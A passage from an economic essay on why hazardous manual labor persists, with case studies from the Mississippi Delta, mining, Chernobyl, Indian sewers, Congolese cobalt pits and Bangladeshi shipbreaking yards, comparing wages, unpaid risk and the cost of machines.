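The Mississippi flood of 1927 provided another test. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles, and many Black laborers and sharecroppers left the area for good. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compared 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee by how much of their land had flooded. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen about 14 percent in fully flooded counties relative to dry ones in the same state, but the value of farm equipment was still about the same in both. By 1940 the equipment's value was 46 to 81 percent higher in the flooded counties, depending on the statistical controls, and it was still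 well above that of the dry counties in 1970.

The migration of workers is a more likely cause of the gap than the replacement of equipment lost in the flood. If farmers had simply replaced old equipment that washed away with new, the gap should have opened at once and closed as the dry counties replaced their own equipment, but it widened for years. Counties along other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, went through no comparable change.

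Landowners did not welcome the change. Planters had great influence over the Red Cross refugee camps, which issued passes for workers to return to the plantations that asked for them. In May 1927, the National Guard whipped 21 Black workers for trying to escape from one camp. If owners had expected machines to make them richer, land values in the flooded counties should have jumped after the flood, but they did not. This makes sense if planters were already using the most profitable method available, which was to employ workers who had few other places to go. Labor in the Mississippi Delta was cheap partly because of laws and violence.

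Planters were also slow to buy tractors for a practical reason. Until mechanical cotton pickers arrived, they needed many workers at harvest and often hired them by the year. A tractor could have done the spring plowing, but it would have saved little in labor costs because the planter was keeping those workers until autumn anyway. When no machine can do one step of a job, people may therefore keep doing other steps that a machine could take over.

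### The miners nobody replaced

Mining is where this research comes closest to hazardous work. In the 1920s, Congress set quotas that sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe, while leaving Canadians and Mexicans exempt. Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*, divided the United States into 460 local areas and measured how exposed each was:

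exposure = sum over countries of (share of the area's 1900 population born there) × (share of expected immigration from there that the quota blocked)

The quotas barely affected Germans, so an area with many Italians was more exposed than one with as many Germans. The study then compared how more and less exposed areas changed from before the quotas to 1930.

City factories found other workers, including Americans from elsewhere and immigrants from Canada and Mexico, and did not add machinery. Farms shifted toward wheat, which takes more equipment and less labor than corn or hay. Immigrants had made up 41 percent of the country's mining workforce in 1900. In mining areas, each extra percentage point of exposure meant about 1.4 fewer newly arrived immigrant miners per 100 working-age men, and nobody replaced them.

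Mining companies did not replace them with machines either. The number of mines and capital spending per miner both appear to have fallen in the more exposed states, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Abramitzky and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of suitable machines, since miners still did much of the drilling, blasting and loading by hand in 1920. Spending on machinery and supplies per worker rose by 24 percent between 1919 and 1939 and then by 800 percent over the next fifteen years.

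That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The inventor Joseph Joy patented a coal-loading machine in 1919, so mine owners had at least one design to consider. American coal also suffered in the 1920s from too many mines and growing competition from oil. The study compares 44 states in only two years, 1909 and 1929, so it cannot easily separate the effects of those troubles from the effects of losing immigrants. It does show that an industry short of workers may simply produce less. If so, fewer miners would have died because fewer people were mining, even if each mine was as deadly as before.

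All of these events changed the supply of workers, not how dangerous a job was or who paid for the harm, and the studies measured wages, crops and equipment rather than deaths. Most of the evidence concerns American farms. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang, 2024), a study of the migration of Black Americans out of the South, still describes the evidence that labor scarcity brings development as limited. It seems fairly safe to conclude that employers short of labor adopt machines faster when usable ones exist.

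Applying this to danger also assumes that employers respond to a charge for deaths as they do to a shortage of workers. The effect then depends heavily on the size of the charge. In the invented example of ten workers who each cost their employer $1,904, unpaid risk at the local value of life was $196 a worker. Charging the employer for it would raise the price of labor by about 10 percent, enough to justify switching to a machine only if the machine was already nearly competitive. At a value of life of $10 million, the same risk would make each worker more than eleven times as expensive, and almost any working machine would be cheaper.

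### Do robots go where the danger is?

If inventors follow the price of labor, as Hicks thought, they may not work on the jobs that hurt the most people. Robotics researchers often justify their machines as relieving people of "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work. Nakajima and colleagues collected 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase, and found that only 25 (2.7 percent) defined any of the three words and 80 (8.7 percent) named specific jobs, most often pilot, soldier and farmer.

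These counts suggest that researchers rarely begin with evidence about who gets hurt. They don't show that the robots are useless for safety, since a paper can describe a real hazard well without defining a slogan. The jobs researchers name are also ones where large buyers, such as armed forces and big farms, can pay for robots. A contractor who hires men by the day to clean drains usually cannot, and that probably influences which machines engineers build.

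The evidence on workplace injuries is thin. Few countries break down injuries by migration status or by whether a job is formal, although the hazards may be concentrated among migrants and informal workers. Figures for small occupations also vary widely from year to year. For example, so few people work as elephant trainers that a few deaths can make the job look extremely dangerous, even though nobody dies doing it in most years.

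Where industrial robots do arrive, physical injuries tend to fall. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) linked robots to fewer injuries but more drug and alcohol deaths in American regions. They also followed individual German workers over time. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots made these workers' jobs about 4 percent less physically intense and reduced disability by 5 percent, with no significant effect on satisfaction with life and work. Because the German data track individuals, the result does not merely reflect healthier people taking jobs alongside robots.

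Robots seem to make only some factories safer. In *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* (Social Europe, 2025), Marco De Simone, Dario Guarascio and Jelena Reljic summarize their study of manufacturing in 18 European countries from 2011 to 2019. On average, more robots led to fewer injuries and deaths. But the gains appeared only in high-tech industries, not in low-tech industries, where a large share of accidents happen. The benefit was clearest in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, which have strong unions and worker protections, and weaker in a middle group that included Germany, France and Italy. In countries with weak protections, such as Poland, Hungary and Greece, the researchers found no significant link between robots and safety.

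They suggest that low-tech firms buy robots mainly to cut costs, then speed up the work and skimp on training. That may well be true, since a robot that takes over heavy lifting may also set a faster pace for the people beside it. Another possibility is that workers in countries with weak labor protections are more afraid to report injuries. Official figures would then miss many of the accidents that robots prevent, and a real benefit might not show up in the data.

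The researchers also reject the idea that injuries fall only because robots replace the people who would have suffered them, citing a meta-analysis that found robots had little or no effect on total employment. But an American study by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Nakajima and colleagues cite, linked robots to lower employment from 1990 to 2007, especially among workers without college degrees. Even if total employment stays the same, a welder who loses a factory job may end up on a building site, where the work can be more dangerous. The fall in factory injuries would then overstate the gain in safety for that worker.

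### Chernobyl's roof and India's sewers

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, people did dangerous work mainly because no adequate machine existed. A reactor exploded there in April 1986 and threw radioactive graphite and pieces of fuel onto the neighboring roofs. That autumn, the authorities wanted the debris pushed back into the ruined reactor before builders enclosed it in a concrete and steel shelter.

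Soviet authorities first tried to clear the radioactive debris from the roofs at Chernobyl with robots, including one from West Germany and several from Soviet engineers who had worked on lunar rovers. Some got stuck in the rubble, and radiation destroyed the electronics of others. Robots cleared only about a tenth of the debris. The rest was left to 3,828 men known as "bio-robots", mostly soldiers and reservists, who ran out with shovels for a minute or two at a time.

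The men received an estimated average dose of 250 millisieverts. Radiation agencies commonly assume that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. At that rate, each man's chance rose by about 1.25 points, which implies roughly 48 deaths across the group. Even at $1 million per life, a robot that could have done the job would have been worth $48 million to Soviet society. The state had already obtained and tried robots, so it is hard to argue that cheap labor kept it from using machines.

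Cheap labor may still have affected the schedule. The authorities were in a hurry to finish the shelter and to restart the reactor next door, which ran again from December 1987. They could have spent longer developing electronics that withstood radiation, but that would have delayed the work and left the debris exposed for longer. Because the state could order reservists onto the roof, it never had to find out how much pay volunteers would have demanded. If it had needed to pay volunteers, it might have waited longer for a better robot.

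In India's sewers, by contrast, usable machines are on the market and the law favors their use. A 2013 act forbids employers to send people into sewers or septic tanks without protective gear and other safety measures. A first offense can bring up to two years in prison, a fine of up to Rs 200,000, or both. Even so, hundreds more workers have died since the act passed.

The fine alone is too small to make the robot cheaper than manual cleaning, even if courts imposed it often. At list price, Kumbakonam's robot would have cost about Rs 150,000 a year more than cleaning by hand. To make up that difference, the town would have to expect the maximum fine in at least three years out of four. Prison would be a stronger deterrent, but convictions under the act are rare, so officials and contractors can treat the ban as a small and unlikely expense.

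The act also lets people enter sewers with the right equipment, so it does not require anyone to buy a robot. Yet most of the dead workers in the government's audit had no safety gear, so their employers had not obeyed the law even in the cheaper way.

The lack of safety gear is better evidence of employers' motives than the lack of robots is. A town might reasonably decide against a robot because it costs more than the risk reduction is worth or does not fit the local pipes, but neither reason applies to a harness and a gas detector. If this equipment halved a 1-in-500 yearly risk of death, it would be worth $275 a year for each worker, even at the value of a statistical life that income scaling gives for India. A crew can share a detector for several years, so the cost per worker is probably well below that. An employer that bore the full cost of a death would buy the equipment. The most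 likely reason so many do not is that the worker's family or the state bears the loss.

Caste helps keep the supply of workers steady. Most of the people who clean India's sewers are Dalits, whom the caste system has long confined to work that others consider unclean, and discrimination still limits what other jobs they can get. Planters in the Delta had to change their methods after the 1927 flood because the workers were gone, but a contractor in Delhi can usually replace a worker who dies in a sewer with another from the same settlement.

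## Why do hand-dug mines survive alongside driverless trucks?

Workers are much harder to find in the Pilbara, a desert region of Western Australia, where iron-ore companies have to fly in most of their truck drivers, house them at the mine and pay them well over A$100,000 a year. Rio Tinto, one of those companies, began testing driverless trucks there in 2008. Each truck follows a mapped route between the digging machine and the crusher, finds its position by satellite, and stops when its sensors detect an obstacle. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, oversee the fleet.

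By July 2026, surface mines worldwide had 5,684 trucks equipped to run without a driver, 3,843 of them in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). Some of these trucks may still have drivers. Australia had the second most. Its fleet grew from 927 in 2024 to 1,024 in 2025, while China's grew from 562 to 2,090, the trade publication Mining Technology reported. Even in Australia, most haul trucks still have drivers.

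### What makes driverless trucks worth buying

A truck that runs day and night needs several drivers. According to Mining Technology, the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia used to need about 1,200 drivers for some 300 trucks, or four per truck. At Australian pay, four drivers cost more than A$400,000 a year, plus flights and housing if the site is remote.

Driverless trucks also run longer because they do not stop for meals or shift changes. Rio Tinto reported that in 2017 each one ran about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 percent less. The company has a reason to publicize good results, but Australian mines have kept buying the trucks for well over a decade, which suggests the savings are real.

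In China, the case for driverless trucks seems to depend more on wages. *Green unmanned mining trucks help Inner Mongolia slash emissions* (Wei and Yuan, 2025) describes a coal mine where 135 driverless trucks were to replace 325 drivers and save about 4 million yuan a month in labor, or roughly 356,000 yuan a year per truck. The chairman of a mining contractor told The Asset that a driverless truck cost about 1.5 million yuan and an ordinary one 1 million. The saved wages would cover the difference in about 17 months, before the cost of the control room, network and software. Daily output would be almost the same, since the driverless trucks worked at 90 percent of a human driver's efficiency but for 21 hours a day instead of 19 (0.9 × 21/19 ≈ 0.99).

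The danger to drivers adds little to the case for driverless trucks, and a mining company that ignored it would still have good reason to buy them. The drivers earn about $20,000 a year. If each faced a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death, and the value of a statistical life were $2 million, the expected harm would be $200 a year, or 1 percent of pay.

China's driverless fleet grew almost sevenfold in two years. Pay did not rise nearly as fast, so wages cannot explain that growth. Government policy and cheaper Chinese-made trucks probably explain more of the timing. In 2020, national guidelines set 2025 as the target for driverless haulage in open-pit coal mines. A later notice encouraged mines producing at least 3 million tons a year to automate and to use robots in hazardous posts, according to China Daily. GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Work Safety has announced incentive policies*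 (2025) reports that in December 2025 the mine safety regulator offered extra points in safety assessments to coal mines with intelligent equipment.

These policies set targets and rewards, and none forbids a mine to employ drivers. State-owned mining companies may still follow them where the savings are small. Chinese mining deaths fell by 6.1 percent in 2025 (Xinhua, 2025), but driverless trucks can account for only part of that, since many of the country's miners work underground.

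### Digging by hand in Kolwezi

In artisanal mining, individuals or small groups dig with hand tools or little machinery, often informally. It employs an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo and supports more than 10 million others, according to Creamer Media's *Around 30 people killed in Congo copper mine incident, officials say*. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 of these miners dig for cobalt, a battery metal, mostly around the southeastern city of Kolwezi.

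In allAfrica's *À Kolwezi, l'indemnisation des mineurs artisanaux déguerpis de Kamilombe jugée «dérisoire»* (2026), the owner of a pit at Kamilombe, a site in Kolwezi, said he hired seven men and expected to pay them for eight months before they reached ore, at a total cost of about 16 million francs, or $8,000. He said he gave each man 20,000 francs a day for food and transport and 50,000 every Saturday, but that would come to more than 40 million. The 16 million figure makes sense if the 20,000 was for the whole crew, in which case each man got about $34 a week.

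| | Driverless open-pit mine | Hand-dug pit in Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | About $3.1 billion for Gudai-Darri, a Rio Tinto iron mine | About $8,000 for one pit |
| Ore | Large deposit near the surface | Small, rich pockets that a person can follow |
| Yearly pay | More than A$100,000 for an Australian driver, about $20,000 for a Chinese one | About $1,800 for a hired digger |
| Yearly output per worker | Ore worth several million dollars | Cobalt worth a few thousand dollars |
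| Legal title | Long lease that a company can borrow against | Often none |
| Deaths | About 3 per 100,000 Australian mine workers a year | Unknown |

The output figures are rough. Rio Tinto planned for Gudai-Darri to produce 43 million tonnes of iron ore a year with about 600 permanent workers. Congolese diggers have produced perhaps 100 kilograms of cobalt each in a good year.

Hand-dug mines survive partly because some veins of ore are too narrow for trucks. A truck that carries more than 200 tonnes needs wide ramps and years of steady digging to pay for itself, while a man with a chisel can follow a narrow vein, and there may be no adequate machine for that work. But mining companies want much of the land around Kolwezi for open pits, so machines could extract a good deal of the ore that people now dig by hand. The diggers there lack the capital to buy machines and the legal right to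 stay long enough to pay for them.

Diggers also have little control over the price. A digger usually sells ore by the bag to a trading depot, which weighs it, tests it with a handheld X-ray device and pays according to the metal content. If the device shows 1.5 percent cobalt in ore that contains 2 percent, the digger loses at least a quarter of his pay, and he seldom has his own device to check the result. Where a company holds the mining permit, it may let people dig only if they sell to the company or its chosen buyer. The pit owner, the cooperative and sometimes officials also take a share.

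Hand-diggers' share of Congo's cobalt changes with the price. Common estimates put it at 10 to 30 percent until around 2020. It fell to a few percent after cobalt prices collapsed in 2023, because many diggers switched to copper, which occurs in the same rocks. In October 2026, the state paid evicted pit owners at Kamilombe $1,200 for a copper pit and $400 for a cobalt pit, which suggests that copper was still the more valuable find.

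When a pit collapses, the dead miners' families usually bear most of the loss. The depot buys ore but doesn't employ the miners, so it owes no compensation, and *L* in the cost formula is zero. The pit owner loses the shaft. A cooperative or the government may help with a funeral, but miners rarely have insurance.

Whether this unpaid risk keeps hand mining competitive is less clear. If one digger in 500 died each year, and a life were valued at $107,000, the figure that income scaling gives for an average low-income country, the expected harm would be $214 per digger a year, or about 12 percent of a hired digger's pay. Buyers could probably cover that when metal prices are high. If a life were valued at $10 million, the harm would be $20,000 per digger a year, and few hand-dug pits could stay in business if they had to pay for it. At the lower value, low pay does more than unpaid risk to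 make hand-dug ore cheap.

### Mulondo and the gold pits

On November 15, 2025, a bridge at the Kalando mine in Mulondo, about 42 kilometers southeast of Kolwezi, collapsed when a crowd rushed onto it, killing dozens of people. The province's interior minister said diggers had forced their way in despite a ban on access during heavy rain. SAEMAPE, the government agency for artisanal mining, reported that gunfire from soldiers guarding the site had started the panic. The minister counted at least 32 dead and the agency at least 40 (Africanews, 2025), while an agency official told Reuters that 49 had died (Mining Technology, 2025). A human rights group called for an independent investigation into the army's role.

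If SAEMAPE is right, these deaths came from a dispute over who could use the land, and better pit supports would not have prevented them. A company called PAJECLEM had taken over the site and evicted the people who dug there, but many had gone back.

According to allAfrica's *Louis Watum lance un nouveau modèle de cohabitation minière* (2026), PAJECLEM agreed to give up two "mining squares" to COMIKAN, a diggers' cooperative, so that diggers could return, and the mines minister oversaw the return on November 2, 2026. The Rio Times' *Congo Deal Would Reopen Deadly Mine Site* (2026) called the deal unconfirmed.

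The details of the minister's visit come from La Prospérité, a Kinshasa newspaper that praises him at length. A second article from the newspaper, *Louis Watum concrétise la relance des activités minières* (allAfrica, 2026), describes the 2025 disaster as a collapse and does not mention the soldiers. The articles specify the date, the parties and the land, so the visit probably took place. They are weaker evidence that the company will keep its word or that people are digging again.

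The terms would also leave the site crowded. A Congolese mining square covers about 85 hectares, so the 25,000 diggers the newspaper expects to benefit would have about 68 square meters each. Pits that close together can weaken one another's walls.

Two gold-mine collapses in 2026 killed even more people. On August 18, tunnels collapsed at Zamboye, in the west of the Central African Republic. A Red Cross volunteer and a local official put the death toll at more than 100 (Associated Press, *Death toll in mine collapse in Central African Republic rises*, 2026). The mines minister counted 49 dead and gave their nationalities (Wahab, *Central African Republic closes gold mine after collapse kills 49*, 2026). The minister may have counted only the bodies that officials had identified, and a prosecutor said at the time that the count was not final.

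On September 13, a shaft at the al-Zara gold mine in West Kordofan, Sudan, collapsed and brought down connected shafts. A monitoring group first reported more than 70 people "dead or missing", but the headline of Canadian Mining Journal's *Sudan gold mine collapse kills at least 70 miners* (2026) gave the figure as deaths alone. A doctors' network counted at least 67 deaths. *Gold mine collapse kills at least 82, dozens still missing* (Nibramich, 2026) reports that volunteers had recovered 82 bodies by September 16, with dozens of people still missing. Rescuers reportedly had one privately owned forklift to reach people more than 30 meters down.

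Informal mines seldom keep a list of who is underground, so the death tolls may never be established and nobody can calculate a reliable death rate. At the Australian rate of about 3 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, a workforce of 25,000 would have one death about every 16 months, whereas at least 32 people died at Mulondo in one day. That comparison overstates the usual gap because it uses a site where a disaster happened, but small collapses that kill one or two people often go unreported.

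### What machines did for American coal miners

The United States has a long record of how miners' safety changes when machines replace most of them. In 1950, United Mine Workers leader John L. Lewis made a deal with the large coal companies. The companies paid high wages and a royalty on each ton of coal for miners' pensions and medical care, and the union accepted machines that would put many of its members out of work. Lewis preferred a small, well-paid workforce to a large, poor one. Mines soon adopted the continuous miner, a machine that tears coal from the seam with a toothed cutting head and loads it, replacing crews who had drilled, blasted and loaded in separate steps.

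Federal records list about 483,000 coal miners and 643 accidental deaths in 1950, compared with 133,000 miners and 203 deaths in 1969. Total output was about the same in both years, so deaths per ton fell by about two thirds.

The work had not become safer for those who still did it. Each miner's chance of dying in an accident was about 1.3 in 1,000 in 1950 and 1.5 in 1,000 in 1969. Miners worked more days a year by 1969, so the risk per hour probably changed little. The machines saved lives mainly by reducing the number of people exposed, and some of that reduction came from the growth of surface mining.

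Continuous mining machines also produced more fine dust than hand tools, and their operators worked close to the cutting head. Breathing coal dust for years scars the lungs and causes black lung, which has no cure. The disease has contributed to more than 76,000 American miners' deaths since 1968, far more than accidents have caused over the same period. Many of those miners had started work before the new machines arrived, so mechanization caused only some of the deaths.

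In 1969, after a mine explosion killed 78 men in West Virginia and miners in the state went on strike over black lung, Congress limited dust in coal mines. The disease became much rarer over the next three decades, then returned. By 2018, government researchers were finding signs of it in about one in five long-serving miners in central Appalachia. The thick coal seams there were running out, and machines working thinner seams cut through more of the surrounding rock. This releases silica dust, which is more harmful than coal dust.

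The companies that bought the machines in the 1950s paid little of the cost of black lung among their operators. Federal taxpayers financed the first benefits, and a tax on coal later covered part of the cost. A cost comparison from 1950 would therefore have made the machines look cheaper than they were, because the harm to operators appeared decades later and others paid for most of it.

Driverless trucks, unlike continuous miners, don't need anyone nearby to run them. They keep drivers away from crashes and dust, but mechanics still work on the trucks and other people still drive around the pit. How much a machine improves safety depends on where the remaining workers have to be.

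The 350,000 coal jobs that disappeared also matter to the comparison. Many Appalachian miners moved to factory cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. Others stayed in counties with little other work, and in the early 1960s the union's medical fund stopped covering many of the unemployed.

### What happens to the diggers

Congolese diggers have fewer other jobs to turn to, which is a strong argument against replacing them. A modern mine may employ several hundred people where thousands used to dig. It pays taxes and much better wages, but most of the former diggers will not get jobs there, and the profits may leave the region.

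Economists have found some support for this argument in West Africa. Rémi Bazillier and Victoire Girard found that households near artisanal gold sites in Burkina Faso spent more when the gold price rose, while new industrial mines brought no similar gain in local spending. Their study measured spending rather than deaths or illness, so it shows that the income is real but not whether it is worth the danger.

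The case of Kamilombe suggests that diggers may lose this income for little in return. In October 2026, the authorities began moving more than 20,000 diggers off the site for a joint venture involving Gécamines, the state mining company. Only about 6,000 pit owners were to receive money, and the men they had hired got nothing. Shadrack Mukad, who heads a Congolese group that works on mining, says the law requires paying a property's assessed value plus 50 percent. For the $8,000 pit, that would be $12,000, ten times the copper rate.

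The government promised the diggers a new zone about 60 kilometers from central Kolwezi, according to Radio Okapi's *Début processus de délocalisation et d’indemnisation de plus de 20 000 creuseurs* (2026). A legal zone helps only if it has ore that people can reach by hand and buyers close enough to sell to, and many earlier zones did not have both.

There is little systematic evidence on what displaced diggers do next, but many seem to keep digging. Evicted men returned to Mulondo. The authorities had closed Zamboye before the collapse, according to ABC News' *Central African Republic shuts down collapsed gold mining site* (2026), but people were still working there. Miningmx's *Illegal miners return to Eurasian Resources’ Congo cobalt site* (2026) reports that armed men in uniform and groups of diggers began occupying part of an industrial cobalt project near Kolwezi in August 2026. Closing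 a pit can make the work more dangerous, because illegal diggers may work at night, pay guards to let them in, and avoid the inspectors who might warn them about a weak wall.

Fairly simple machines can make hand mining safer. From 2018 to 2020, the mining company Chemaf and the commodity trader Trafigura ran a project at Mutoshi, near Kolwezi, where excavators stripped away the soil and rock above the ore so that diggers could work in shallow open pits instead of tunnels. The companies also fenced the site, checked who entered and supplied protective gear. The project stopped when the pandemic began, but it shows that a mine can use machines for the most dangerous step and still employ thousands of people.

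A pit owner at Kamilombe spent $8,000 on digging by hand. If an excavator costs $1,000 a day, he could have hired one for eight days with that money, and neighboring owners could have pooled their money to open a wider, safer pit. But an excavator needs room, and the owners would have had to trust that the state would let them stay. This man lost his pit before it produced anything, and the authorities were offering at most $1,200 for one.

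## Why are most ships still cut up by hand?

Shipbreakers have the capital that Kolwezi's diggers lack. A yard in Bangladesh may pay more than $10 million for one old ship, then send in men with gas torches to cut it apart. Most South Asian yards use beaching, which means running a ship onto a tidal flat at high tide and cutting it up there. India, Bangladesh and Pakistan do about 80 percent of the world's shipbreaking, according to *EU Parliament objects inclusion of two Indian ship recycling facilities* (Silva, 2026).

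### From the owner to the steel mill

The *HL Ras Laffan*, a liquefied natural gas (LNG) carrier, belonged to H-Line Shipping of South Korea. Shipping databases link its sale for scrap to GMS, according to *Nine Workers Killed at Hong Kong Convention-Certified Shipbreaking Yard in Bangladesh* (Schuler, 2026). GMS is a cash buyer, a dealer that pays the owner up front and resells the ship to a yard. Renamed *Rasi*, the ship reached Chattogram, Bangladesh's main port, in July 2025 and ran ashore at the Ferdous Steel yard later that month.

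Owners use cash buyers because yards often pay with bank credit and may try to renegotiate if steel prices fall during the last voyage. The cash buyer takes over that risk, and the owner never signs a contract with the yard. Cash buyers also commonly reflag a ship to a country such as Comoros or St. Kitts and Nevis for its final trip, which changes which country's recycling rules the ship must follow.

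Buyers price a ship by its weight when empty. In 2025 South Asian yards paid very roughly $440 a ton, so a carrier of the *Rasi*'s type, at around 30,000 tons, would have been worth about $13 million. The yard earns this back by selling the steel, engines, pumps and furniture. Bangladeshi mills heat much of the hull plate and roll it into construction bars without melting it, so they pay more for it than for ordinary scrap. Chattogram's yards turn over $2.46 billion a year and supply more than half of the country's scrap steel, according to *Toxic gas leak at Bangladesh shipbreaking yard kills at least eight workers* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

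Very little of the money goes to the cutters. If 250 men worked on the ship for eight months at 16,000 taka a month (about $130), the minimum wage Bangladesh set for shipbreaking in 2018, they would earn a total of $260,000, or 2 percent of the ship's price. Yards often hire the cutters through labor contractors. By the time cutting starts, the former owner and the cash buyer have been paid, and neither employs anyone on the beach.

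### The deaths on the *Rasi*

On August 14, 2026, toxic gas killed nine workers aboard the *Rasi* and injured several others. Police first reported six deaths, then eight after two of the injured died. One of the nine was 17, although Bangladesh bars people under 18 from shipbreaking.

Officials from the Department of Explosives said hydrogen sulfide had built up in a confined tank, according to IANS's *Rising accident rate exposes Bangladesh claim of 'green' shipbreaking yards* (2026). Bacteria make this gas when organic matter rots in stagnant water. It smells of rotten eggs at low concentrations, but at high ones it deadens the sense of smell and can knock a person out within a few breaths. The standard precautions are to blow fresh air through the tank, lower a gas detector into it before anyone enters, and keep rescuers outside with their own air supply.

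Mahbubul Hasan, a senior factory inspection official, said investigators were still examining where the gas came from and whether the yard had taken adequate precautions. If it hadn't, cost is unlikely to be the reason, since a gas detector and a fan cost a few hundred dollars each and the ship cost millions. A cutting robot would have helped less than this equipment, because someone would probably still have had to enter the tanks to clean and inspect them.

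Factory inspectors had begun legal action against Ferdous Steel a month earlier over repeated safety failures, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a coalition that campaigns against beaching. The yard kept operating. After the deaths, the Bangladesh Environmental Lawyers Association called for an independent investigation and for the authorities to shut the yard down.

Workers cut large blocks from the hull and let them drop, or drag them up the beach with winches, and a torch can ignite oil vapor left in a tank or pipe. The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, analyzed data from the Bangladesh Institute of Labour Studies and found that falling girders and other heavy objects, failed cranes or wires, and gas explosions caused most accidents. Old ships also contain asbestos and lead paint. Doctors who examined about 100 Bangladeshi shipbreakers in the 2010s found asbestosis, a scarring of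 the lungs, in roughly a third. The men may not have been typical, but the finding suggests that accident counts miss much of the harm.

The institute recorded 84 accidents, 15 deaths and 81 injuries between June 26, 2025 and August 14, 2026. The IANS headline refers to a rising accident rate, but the article gives no figure for any earlier period. Nine of the 15 deaths presumably happened on the *Rasi*, which would leave six others in nearly 14 months. In its annual reports, the NGO Shipbreaking Platform counted at least 24 deaths in Bangladesh in 2019, and nine in all of South Asia in 2024. Those figures do not establish a trend in either direction, because they come from a different organization and the number of ships changes from year to year.

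The Bangladeshi injury count is almost certainly too low. It includes about five nonfatal injuries for every death, while British employers report more than 400 for every death at work. Shipbreaking is deadlier than most British work, but a gap that large suggests most injuries on the beach go unrecorded.

### A certified yard

Ferdous Steel held a certificate of compliance with the Hong Kong Convention, a ship recycling treaty that governments adopted in 2009 and took effect on June 26, 2025. Under the treaty, a ship going for scrap must carry an inventory of its hazardous materials, and the yard must write a recycling plan for that particular ship. Governments authorize the yards and must make sure they comply. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan have all joined, and Bangladesh has declared 23 of its 31 yards "green".

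The Convention also requires yards to have procedures for making enclosed spaces safe before anyone enters or cuts into them, so its text covered the danger that killed the men on the *Rasi*. But a certificate can confirm only that a yard has suitable equipment and written procedures on the day of an audit, not that a foreman tests the air in a tank on an ordinary day. More unannounced inspections, which the NGO Shipbreaking Platform has called for, would address that weakness better than more paperwork.

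The treaty itself also has gaps. It does not ban beaching or set up a fund for the families of workers who die. It also does not make former owners liable for accidents, so a shipowner can follow every rule in the Convention and still have no financial stake in whether the cutters survive. It exempts warships and ships under 500 gross tons, a measure of a ship's volume, and contains few rules on waste after it leaves the yard.

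### Why yards don't buy machines

Workers in Turkey and Europe also cut ships with torches, but they have more equipment. At Aliağa, in western Turkey, where the tide is slight, yards pull the bow onto the shore and cranes lift blocks onto paved ground. Western European yards work in dry docks or beside a quay. Many of them use excavators with hydraulic shears, large jaws that cut steel while the operator sits in a cab. The rough figures below are for 2025 and 2026.

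| | Beaching in Bangladesh | Shore yards in Turkey | Docks and quays in western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid to the shipowner, per ton | About $440 | About $270 | Usually less, and some owners have to pay the yard |
| Workers' monthly pay | About $130 at the legal minimum | About $650 at the legal minimum, more for skilled cutters | $3,000 or more |
| Main capital | Beach plot, winches, some cranes and paving | Heavy cranes, paved and drained ground | Dock or quay, heavy cranes, shears, drainage |
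| Workers a $1 million shear must replace to pay for itself | 115 | 23 | 5 |

The last row assumes that the yard borrows the money at 12 percent and repays it in equal yearly installments over the machine's ten-year life, at about $180,000 a year before fuel and repairs. A shear could plausibly replace five cutters, and perhaps 23 at a busy yard, but not 115.

Even when the cost of fatal accidents alone is added, people remain cheaper than this machine unless their lives are valued at close to the rich-country figure. The 15 recorded deaths amount to about 13 a year, or one for every 1,000 workers if about 13,000 people work in the yards. Scaling by income puts the value of a statistical life in Bangladesh at about $200,000, so the expected harm is $200 per worker a year. With that harm included, the shear would still have to replace 102 people to break even. At a value of $10 million per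 life, it would have to replace only 16.

The same is true of the choice of country. Selling a 30,000-ton ship to Bangladesh instead of Turkey brings the owner about $5.1 million more. Bangladeshi yards cut up around 100 ships a year, with about one death for every eight ships. The expected harm per ship is $26,000 at the local value of life, or $1.3 million at $10 million per life. Lower wages account for perhaps another $1 million of the price gap. Steel prices probably account for most of the gap, because Turkish mills melt ship scrap and can import other scrap at around $350 a ton, while Bangladeshi rolling mills may pay $500 a ton for good plate.

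These sums exclude asbestos disease and pollution, which could cost more than accidents. On these figures, a yard could afford much better protection for its workers and still offer shipowners more than its Turkish competitors do. Spending an extra $500,000 per ship on ventilation, gas testing, scaffolding and supervision would use only a tenth of the price gap.

Robots would remove people from more of the cutting. Leviathan, a German company, is developing robots that cut hulls with jets of water and abrasive grit, which avoids both flames that could ignite vapor and fumes from burning paint. A Dutch company, Circular Maritime Technologies, has designed a largely mechanized yard that would cut a ship into blocks and process them under cover. Both approaches are still far from ordinary practice. Mulinaris (2026) reports in *Ship Recycling Lab 2026* that more than 100 recyclers, shipowners,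 steelmakers and others met in October 2026 to discuss how to take cleaner methods "from showcase to scale".

Water jets usually cut thick steel more slowly than torches do, and the yard has to collect the dirty water and grit. Ships also differ, and decades of repairs can make their drawings unreliable, so a robot cannot repeat a fixed program. People still have to remove asbestos, cables and oil before a robot starts cutting. The robot also needs firm ground and a hull that doesn't move. On a tidal flat, the sea comes in twice a day and the ship sinks into the mud, so a Bangladeshi yard that wanted robots would first have to build a dock, which could easily cost more than the robots.

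### Europe's approved list

The European Union (EU) requires large seagoing ships that fly a member state's flag to be scrapped at a yard on its approved list. The February 2026 list included 41 yards, of which 30 were in the EU, Norway and the United Kingdom, ten in Turkey and one in the United States, according to *Why are 110 certified Indian ship recycling yards frozen out by Brussels?* (Loosley, 2026). In July the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed adding two beaching yards at Alang in India, Shree Ram and YSI Recyclers, after concluding that both met the EU's safety and environmental requirements.

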